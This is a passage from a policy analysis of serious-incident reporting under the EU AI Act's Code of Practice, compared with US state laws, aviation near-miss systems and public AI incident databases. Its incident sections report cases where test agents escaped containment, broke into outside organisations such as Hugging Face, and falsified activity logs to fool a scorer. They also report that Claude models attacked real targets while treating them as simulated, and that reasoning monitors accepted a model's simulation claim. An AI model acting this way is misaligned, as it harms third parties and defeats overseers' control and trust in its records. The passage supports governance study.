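The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025), the form's fields match the information required under Commitment 9, and providers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c).

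The Commission also argued that companies should start keeping records before an incident happens. Its reasoning, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises it, is that early signs are often scattered across a company and may be lost or overwritten by the time anyone recognises the incident. For example, a company that deletes its agents' activity logs after a week may be unable to reconstruct an intrusion it discovers a month later.

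The law firm would also expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Its absence is a small flaw for a single case but a larger one for statistics. The power company incident, for example, would produce at least four documents. The Code also lets a signatory cover several similar incidents that occur close together in one set of reports. The number of documents in the AI Office's files could therefore be well above or below the number of incidents.

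None of the nine items covers how much the model was used, and without that information readers can't tell how common incidents are. In cyber tests in late July 2026, agents run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Because the institute reported the total number of runs, readers can see that about 8% of them involved unsanctioned actions.

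The template isn't part of the Code, so the Commission could add fields for a report's status, the number of incidents covered and the scale of use without asking anyone to sign the Code again. Measure 9.2 requires "at least" the nine items, so the template can include others. If companies left the new fields empty, the case for putting them in the Code would be stronger.

### What counts as a serious incident

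Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it directly or indirectly causes any of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't rank these harms by severity, as *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) notes.

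The definition fits model providers awkwardly. A model is the trained component, while a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot with an interface, a memory and access to the web. One company may supply the model and another the system. The Code's test is whether the involvement of the signatory's model directly or indirectly led to the harm. However, its glossary states that the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't resolve how the definition applies to model providers.

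If a man talks to a chatbot for hours every day, develops delusions over several months and kills himself, the case seems to qualify as a serious incident, because the chatbot is an AI system and the result is a death. The provider would have to report it within 10 days of reasonably suspecting that its model had contributed to the death.

It is hard to decide whether it did. The man may have been ill before he used the app, and the provider could argue that nothing malfunctioned because the model responded as intended. The word "indirectly" supports reporting, but the Code doesn't specify how large the model's contribution must be. If another company runs the chatbot, the model's provider may never see the conversations. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the text users supply may be hard to monitor and that logging it raises privacy concerns.

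A single death can be a serious incident without amounting to a systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore receive reports about harms that the Code doesn't oblige every signatory to analyse in full. If several companies reported deaths linked to users' mental health, reviewers could consider adding harm to mental health to the four specified systemic risks.

A break-in during an internal test may not count as a serious incident under the Act. An agent that can run commands and use the internet is plausibly an AI system, even if nobody sells it, but the Act's list of harms doesn't include cyber-attacks. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and when it disclosed the intrusion it was still checking whether customer or partner data had been affected. A provider might have to report such a case as serious harm to property or as an infringement of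 data protection duties. If neither applied, the Code's five-day deadline would cover an event that the Act doesn't define as a serious incident, and the Act's definition would prevail.

Whether the Act covers internal tests is disputed, partly because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) think this exempts internal tests. But the EU AI Act's *Recital 115* extends the reporting duty to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and Commitment 9 covers the whole life of a model. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may apply even to models a company never releases publicly.

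*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. This uncertainty is a serious weakness, because recitals help to interpret EU law but neither they nor a revised Code can override its articles. A revision could still require signatories to describe in their Model Reports any escapes from tests, as part of their separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The AI Office would then have this information for released models without having to call every escape a serious incident.

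The definition works worst for harms that are minor in each case but large in total. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it made the model overly flattering. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that the withdrawal was an example of its ability to undo a release worldwide. Flattery rarely does serious harm in one conversation, but across a very large number of them it could reinforce many bad decisions and some delusions. Under Article 3(49), the update would be a serious incident only if it led to one of the listed harms, such as serious harm to at least one person's health.

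Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems how to count harm from one model when it is spread over many people or products, and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The rule on fundamental rights could instead produce too many reports, because it doesn't require the infringement to be serious. On a literal reading, a model that repeatedly gave discriminatory advice to employers could produce thousands of reportable incidents. Guidance could call for a single report on a repeated failure, with an estimate of how many people it affected.

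### What the AI Office has received

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, although OpenAI told the institute that it had internal plans for responding to AI safety incidents. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in summer 2026 were the first public test of such plans. Both companies briefed the Commission before they disclosed the break-ins, but an informal briefing is not necessarily the initial report that Measure 9.3 requires.

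The AI Office then sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to both Wright and Mätzler. According to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient.

On 7 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it, but declined to say when it had arrived. The Spanish news agency EFE, in a story carried by ABC Color, linked the report to the German wiki, where independent researchers had counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between May and July. Hennis also made this link and wondered why OpenAI had filed the report, since nobody had died, critical infrastructure had kept running and the damage to the wiki hardly amounted to serious harm to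 property.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, published on 18 September, contradicts this, reporting that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in but not of the wiki. Regnier's quoted words fit either account, because he confirmed "an" incident report without saying which incident it covered. OpenAI may therefore never have filed the report on the wiki, which Hennis explained as a choice to report more than the law required.

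The Commission was clearer about a third case, involving RubyGems, an online library of software packages. A spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on it. Independent security researchers had disclosed that OpenAI's agents targeted the site in May, including by trying to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this. According to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*, the company told AFP that its systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Ruby Central, which runs the library, had suspended new registrations for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files.

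Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. That is plausible, but OpenAI might also have lacked evidence of serious harm. In the same week, it published further cases of what it called misalignment, meaning unexpected actions by its models. It also announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including which models were involved, to get the overall picture it lacked. ECO reported that when Virkkunen announced the questions, she said other companies had also had incidents and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

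Shorter reporting deadlines won't help if a company hasn't noticed an incident. If the answers to the November questions show that companies mostly missed incidents, reviewers should look first at the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5, which signatories currently only have to consider. If companies knew about incidents and didn't report them, clearer definitions and enforcement would help more than better monitoring.

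### Reporting laws in the United States

As of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The Chinese rules that the Future of Life Institute describes mainly concern unlawful content, which providers must remove and report. Since July 2025, three US states have passed laws that are closer to the Code than these Chinese rules are.

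California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and a death or injury results;
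- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes a death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version would have tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The same article describes Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, as a similar law. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). If auditors are allowed to examine a company's internal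 incident records, they could find events that it should have reported.

The EU and US triggers lead to quite different results when applied to the same events:

| Event | EU Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| One death after long chatbot use | Report within 10 days if the company reasonably suspects its model's involvement | Probably no report, unless the developer lost control of the model |
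| Break-in during an internal test, with nobody hurt | Disputed; within 5 days if the event qualifies | Report only if the model deceived its developer and materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Many small harms from one model | Report if any single case meets the Act's definition | Report only if a catastrophic risk has materialised |
| Model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, with no harm yet | No incident report | Report if this materially increases catastrophic risk |

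The Code requires companies to report more kinds of actual harm, while the state laws require them to report one dangerous behaviour even if it hasn't harmed anyone. Reports of that behaviour would also be useful to the EU, since it bears directly on loss of control, a risk with few recorded injuries. Large developers that operate in both the EU and these states will have to detect it for the American authorities anyway, so reporting it to the AI Office should take little extra work.

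SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report, from 2027, of anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The Code has no equivalent. Measure 10.2 provides for public summaries of Frameworks and Model Reports, but not of incident reports. The public therefore knows almost nothing about what the AI Office has received, apart from officials' remarks and the companies' own disclosures. The AI Office could publish yearly counts by type of harm and type of cause without naming anyone, although readers might still guess the company if a category contained only one case.

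### Under-reporting and the example of aviation

Companies have reason not to report incidents, because a report can prompt an investigation and possibly a fine. To reduce this deterrent, a recital in the Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis thinks this makes it easier to report a doubtful case. The effect is probably limited, because the recital doesn't stop the AI Office from investigating the facts a company reports.

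Companies also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were failures in running the services, which companies have strong commercial reasons to detect. Harm to a user's health or to someone else's website is probably harder to spot. Whistleblowers and companies that build on the models can also alert the AI Office, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can lead to a formal inquiry. But companies building on a model cannot see its internal tests, so the Office depends on the provider, its staff and the victims for information about those.

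The remedy usually proposed comes from aviation, where people can report near misses with some protection from punishment. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, since 1976. The system was set up after the crash of TWA Flight 514 near Washington in December 1974, when the crew descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

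Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. If someone unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Denmark provides unusually direct evidence that confidentiality and protection from punishment increase reporting. In 2001 it introduced a reporting system that offered both. Danish air traffic controllers had filed about 15 reports in the previous year, and they filed more than 900 in the system's first year, according to *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Nørbjerg, 2003). The increase shows that many incidents had gone unreported. It doesn't show how many accidents the reports prevented, and flying became safer over the same period for many other reasons.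 NASA also warns that the voluntary reports it collects can't be used to measure how common a problem is; they are better suited to discovering that a problem exists.

Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The closest may be an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute found the details of its use unclear, and nothing suggests that the AI Office receives the information.

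Copying the aviation system would require some changes. NASA collects the reports but cannot punish pilots, whereas the AI Office both receives incident reports and enforces the law. Removing names would also protect companies less than it protects pilots, because so few providers have models with systemic risk that a model's description could easily identify its provider. An independent body could collect near-miss reports from companies and their employees and pass on only the technical lesson, for instance that agents had escaped through a tool for installing software.

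A revised Code could commit signatories to reporting near misses to such a body, but it couldn't guarantee immunity from fines under the AI Act. The Commission could still announce that it would treat prompt, voluntary reports as a reason for leniency. EU aviation law already goes further, since Regulation 376/2014 protects staff who report safety problems, except in cases such as wilful misconduct.

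## Investigations of single incidents

An initial incident report can leave out the root cause, so reviewers may not know whether a safeguard was missing, too weak or ignored. Investigators try to find out by putting events in order and working out what contributed to each.

Under Measure 9.2, signatories investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents themselves. The Code doesn't require them to involve outsiders, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to outside investigations of the two best-documented cases of 2026: the break-in at Hugging Face and a series of break-ins by Anthropic's Claude models.

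### A framework for tracing causes

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, noted that the third draft of the Code asked for a root cause analysis without explaining how to do one. The final text doesn't give a method either. Their own framework borrows from accident research in fields such as aviation, where investigators follow a chain of causes back from the harm. It has three categories:

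- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same wherever someone uses it. They include its training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular use: the task, the tools available and the information the agent comes across.
- Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They come closest to the harm, but they arise from the other two kinds of factor.

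Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and follows them, sending a customer's private data to a stranger. The agent's cognitive error was to treat text on the page as an order. The malicious page is a contextual factor, and poor filtering of what the agent reads is a system factor. The developer can improve the filter, and the business using the agent can block the site.

To test such explanations, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system, access to the system itself, and information about its tools. Even the developer may not find a definite answer. After OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering update to GPT-4o, it could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem.

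The framework has no separate category for what a company's staff did. Ezell and his co-authors cite an aviation scheme that does, with levels for supervision and for the whole organisation. Sidhu and colleagues also propose that companies preserve organisational records, such as who could approve a decision and how staff passed warnings upwards. At OpenAI, those records mattered as much as the agents' logs.

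### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had turned off some safeguards in order to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work separately in a closed environment. Instead, they exchanged messages through a service that supplied them with software packages, got onto the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI gave this sequence in its technical report:

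| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs begin leaving one another messages. Some reach the internet, and an internal team notices. |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of the package service. OpenAI takes it offline and starts adding protections. |
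| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert prompts an investigation, and OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes the connection public. |

OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms before the break-in, but the response was weak. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not realise that agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

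Identifying the source of the Hugging Face breach required records from both Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI then found Hugging Face login credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. An incident report based only on the model provider's logs could miss evidence held by the affected company.

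Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

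The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They wrongly believed it would check how they had reached their answers, so some experimented with falsifying the records of their actions. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, but they joined in to help the group.

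In the framework's terms, the impossible tasks and the shared package service were contextual factors, and the mistaken belief about the scorer was a cognitive error. A likely system factor is that OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so thousands probably received such tasks and never joined the message board.

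Accounts differ on why the models attacked Hugging Face. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI said in its first statement that the models were searching for a solution to the evaluation. METR found that they seemed more focused on finding out how the scorer worked than on stealing answers. Better protection for the answers might therefore have done little to prevent the attack.

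OpenAI also changed how it described the main model. In July it used the term "pre-release model", but the technical report describes an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. This difference could decide whether the AI Act applies to the model. METR did not examine whether the prototype would have contributed to later products, such as by generating training data.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

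OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records of cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the search on 23 July and stopped all such tests the same day. By 24 July, they had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

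In each test, Claude had to find hidden information in a fictional network. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that built the test environments, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems and gave the model access to a security company's infrastructure. A research model broke into a third organisation's application.

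The search had missed a fourth case, a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August in a set of transcripts it had overlooked, which it noticed while assembling transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity testing. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and the new search found no other case of similar severity.

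In September, Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation. It had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' behaviour, mainly because Claude's written reasoning treated the targets as simulated. It now concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding clearer signs that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic could not trace this behaviour to a single cause in training.

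A reviewer relying on the July account would have focused on isolating test environments. But a model that behaves this way is also dangerous when it has legitimate internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet for the tests in which the model took unauthorised actions. Stricter isolation would have addressed that case only if the institute had given up testing with a live connection.

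### Which clauses of the Code apply

The safety chapter is meant to cover models before release. Its first recital includes development before a model goes on the market, and a signatory's Framework must take into account the models the signatory is developing or using. The glossary in Zacherl's copy also treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. The chapter therefore still applied to GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI tested it with reduced safeguards.

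The research model is a harder case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the duties in Article 55 apply once a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released this one. A Model Report is also due only when a model goes on the market, so a company can use a highly capable model internally for years without having to write one. The break-in could still require OpenAI to update its Model Report on GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol was involved and Measure 7.6 also counts incidents with similar models.

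The Code's rules on internal testing mainly protect the model. Commitment 6 concerns unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft, so it isn't designed for an agent that attacks another company without moving its own parameters. Yet Appendix 3 calls for signatories to measure the full range of a model's abilities and give testers the version with the fewest safeguards. It includes the model's security as a consideration during such tests, but doesn't mention the security of outside systems. Signatories still have a general duty to keep risks acceptable, including the risk of losing control of a model. But the Code has no specific rule on containing dangerous tests, which is the clearest gap these cases reveal.

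The Code already covers the failed response to OpenAI's alerts. Appendix 4.5 calls for tools that detect intrusions on all networks, and for a security team that responds to alerts in a "timely and effective manner". The glossary's definition of insider threats includes hostile operations by AI models. If OpenAI's duties under the Code applied to this test, enforcing the existing text would make more sense than adding another clause about alerts.

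The chronology also leaves the reporting deadline unclear. If OpenAI first became aware of its models' role in a serious breach on 20 July, the Code's five-day deadline expired on 25 July. But responders had found the compromise of OpenAI's own package service on 5 July. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, and staff knew that agents had caused it, the report was due by 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The Code doesn't specify whether a breach confined to a provider's test infrastructure counts as serious.

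*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two representatives introduced in the US Congress on 23 July. The bill cites the break-in as an example of the danger, but it would probably not have required a report on it, because companies would have to report only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

Anthropic's case shows a gap in the Code's coverage of contractors. The Code requires independent external evaluators to have suitable information security and protect confidential information. Irregular supplied the environments in which Anthropic ran its own tests, and such a supplier isn't necessarily an evaluator. A supplier that depends financially on the signatory also doesn't count as independent. The Code doesn't specifically require anyone to check that a supplier's test environment is closed. Anthropic has since set requirements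 for partners that run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and these could be a starting point for new wording in the Code.

Record-keeping is another weak point. Anthropic was able to find the January break-in in August because it had kept the transcripts. The Code's provisions on keeping records before an incident don't specifically mention full logs of test runs. For independent external evaluations before release, the Code forbids signatories from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission. This protects the integrity of the evaluation, but a company might be unable to search those runs for break-ins later.

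Keeping logs is not enough if an agent can change them. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, although all the falsifications were small tests and easy to spot. The safety chapter doesn't require logs that an agent cannot alter. Genuine logs can also mislead. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they treated the model's claim that it was in a simulation as true.

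### Reliance on the companies' accounts

The companies held most of the evidence in both cases, and OpenAI initially selected what METR's team saw. It provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI supplied a larger, overlapping set of 1,196, and METR substantially revised its report. The team had planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six.

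OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. These did not include whether its safeguards worked, how well it had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes would help. A review of the Code would need answers to all three. The review would have to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it hired, such as the security company CrowdStrike, for information about the missed warnings.

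The terms allowed OpenAI to remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

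METR also depended on one of the two models it was investigating. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for its team to read in six days, so it delegated much of the analysis to agents running that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about, and METR could not rule out that they had deliberately misled it. The team also couldn't experiment with the main research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the kind of reruns that changed Anthropic's explanation.

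Anthropic has agreed to broader terms, which give METR at least eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to speak to staff about confidential matters. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such an investigation would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and establish whether the developer's fixes address the cause. The Code's deadline for a final report is 60 days after a company resolves an incident, which leaves time for this work. The AI Office could also use its own powers, which don't depend on a company's terms.

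Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The alert of 27 June came from a test in which agents were supposed to practise hacking, so some suspicious activity was normal. Outsiders can't tell whether stopping the test would have been ordinary caution without knowing how many similar alerts proved harmless. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is harder to defend, because responders had found two days earlier that someone had taken control of an internal service. Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by establishing what staff knew when they made each decision and how they had handled similar warnings before.

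### What a single case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. OpenAI describes the break-in as the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Providers assessing loss of control can no longer treat such an attack as hypothetical. A single case can also reveal a gap in a clause. The break-in showed that Commitment 6 was written to protect models from theft, not to protect outsiders from models under test, and further break-ins would not make this clearer.

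Investigations of single incidents don't show how often such failures happen, because companies investigate only the incidents that someone notices. The victims in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing. Anthropic's search is a better basis for estimating the rate because it also counted the runs without a known incident, but it covers only one company's tests.

A single case also gives little evidence of what would have happened under slightly different conditions. In July, Anthropic observed that only the newest of the three models had stopped on its own after identifying its target as real, and cautiously suggested that more advanced models might behave better. When researchers later reran that model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most reruns.

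The effect of a new rule is just as uncertain. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses that its agents had used and restricted the requests they could make to the package service. A reviewer could reasonably have recommended both steps, but the agents regained internet access on 8 July, the day after testing resumed.

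## Public databases of AI incidents

The investigation of one break-in can't show whether similar ones have happened at other companies. Public databases of AI incidents can help, because they cover companies whether or not they signed the Code. Signatories already have reason to consult them, because the Code mentions incident databases in its measures on finding serious incidents and analysing risks.

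The number of known incidents is about 1,600, about 9,000 or more than 54,000, depending on the collection. The collections draw on different sources and have different rules for what counts as an incident and for when two reports describe the same one.

### How the four main collections are built

Members of the public and specialists submit news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and editors attach each one to a numbered incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event that harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment and in which an AI system played a part. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but they don't investigate whether an allegation is true.

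The AIID's rules exclude some events that would interest reviewers of the Code. Editors normally leave out errors confined to testing, as well as demonstrations of security flaws that nobody has exploited. They also count a narrow escape as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, they would count a robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not one that detects the problem and shuts itself down. The database therefore contains few examples of safeguards that worked.

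*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that the AIID held over 750 incidents in September 2024. By the end of July 2026, its incident numbers had reached 1618. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reported that editors added 148 incidents from May through July 2026, compared with the 109 Atherton counted for the previous three months. Some of the new entries describe much older events, so the increase partly reflects how many entries the editors processed. Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025.

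The AIID hosts several taxonomies, which outside groups contribute and remain responsible for. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classifies harms as tangible, such as injuries, or intangible. Another records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure that occurred, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". Reviewers could use the harm labels to help decide which risks the Code should name, though labels for causes are more useful for choosing safeguards. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AIID had not applied any of its taxonomies to the whole database.

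The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label every incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID). It collects no incidents of its own, so it grows with the AIID and has the same gaps. Its labels cover who or what caused the harm, whether anyone intended it, whether the system was already in use, and how severe the incident was. They also sort incidents into seven domains and 24 subdomains of risk. In *AI Incident Tracker*, the MIT AI Risk Repository, the project behind the tracker, reports that about half of the incidents were caused intentionally. It also reports that systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of the reports, while the share involving unreliable systems has fallen each year since 2021.

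Only 2% of the incidents in the tracker happened before a system's release. This is weak evidence of how safe internal tests are, because the AIID excludes most failures in testing and the public rarely hears about them. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents became public because they reached other organisations.

The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also relies on human editors and accepts submissions from the public. It covers automated systems that may not use AI and events that only potentially cause harm. Its definition requires a "sudden" event that becomes public, which fits a data leak better than a chatbot's gradual effect on its users. Editors label entries by risk, harm, sector, system and governance.

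*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) counted more than 4,500 reports in the AIAAIC. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the AIAAIC with the AIID in September 2026 and obtained 2,872 separate incidents, which implies that the AIAAIC held more than a thousand that the AIID lacked. The AIAAIC dates entries only by month or year, so short-term trends are hard to identify.

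The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost entirely automated. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them by event. One language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The models then classify each article, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only possible harm.

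Another model uses three articles from prominent outlets to write a summary and add labels such as the type of harm, its severity and the country. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives two different averages for new entries, about 10 and about 30 a day, or roughly 3,700 and 11,000 a year. The number of incidents is rising, but the OECD found that their share of all AI-related news events has remained stable, so much of the growth may come from journalists writing more about AI.

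### How the same event is counted

In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the email. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, included the case in a new database of failures involving AI agents, but found no documented harm to a customer. The published rules of the other collections would lead to quite different counts:

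| Collection | Likely treatment | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An "issue", because nobody exploited the flaw | No incident |
| MIT tracker | Follows the AIID | No incident |
| AIAAIC | Can qualify, because potential harm is enough | One |
| OECD AIM | A hazard, with follow-up stories possibly filed separately | One or more |
| Agent Incident Registry | A demonstrated capability without realised harm | One |

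AIM has repeated entries because it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that the system is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. If a regulator fined Microsoft over the flaw a year later, AIM could treat the fine as a new event. Editors at the AIID attach later lawsuits, fines and corrections to the original incident, though they sometimes create overlapping records on purpose, one for a whole fraud campaign and one for a particularly well-documented victim.

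RiskNet shows how hard it is to remove repeated stories automatically. Zhang and colleagues started with about 683 million records, mostly from news archives. Keyword searches and a language model reduced these to about 777,000 reports on AI risks, of which 264,776 described a specific event. A second model then judged whether pairs of reports described the same incident.

In an early trial, the researchers grouped reports through chains of matches, so if A matched B and B matched C, all three counted as one incident. This put more than 260,000 reports in a single group. They then required every report in a group to match every other one, which produced 54,386 groups averaging about five reports each. In a test using incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, this stricter method counted 476 incidents when there were actually 351. If it overcounted by the same proportion across the whole dataset,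 the true number would be closer to 40,000.

Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the AIID, the AIAAIC and AIM and counted 9,001 incidents since 2016. They first removed AIM entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. They also instructed their language model to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because merging records of different incidents would erase one of them. This is sensible for someone searching for cases, but it leaves duplicates that make the total too high.

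### Gaps in coverage and unreliable labels

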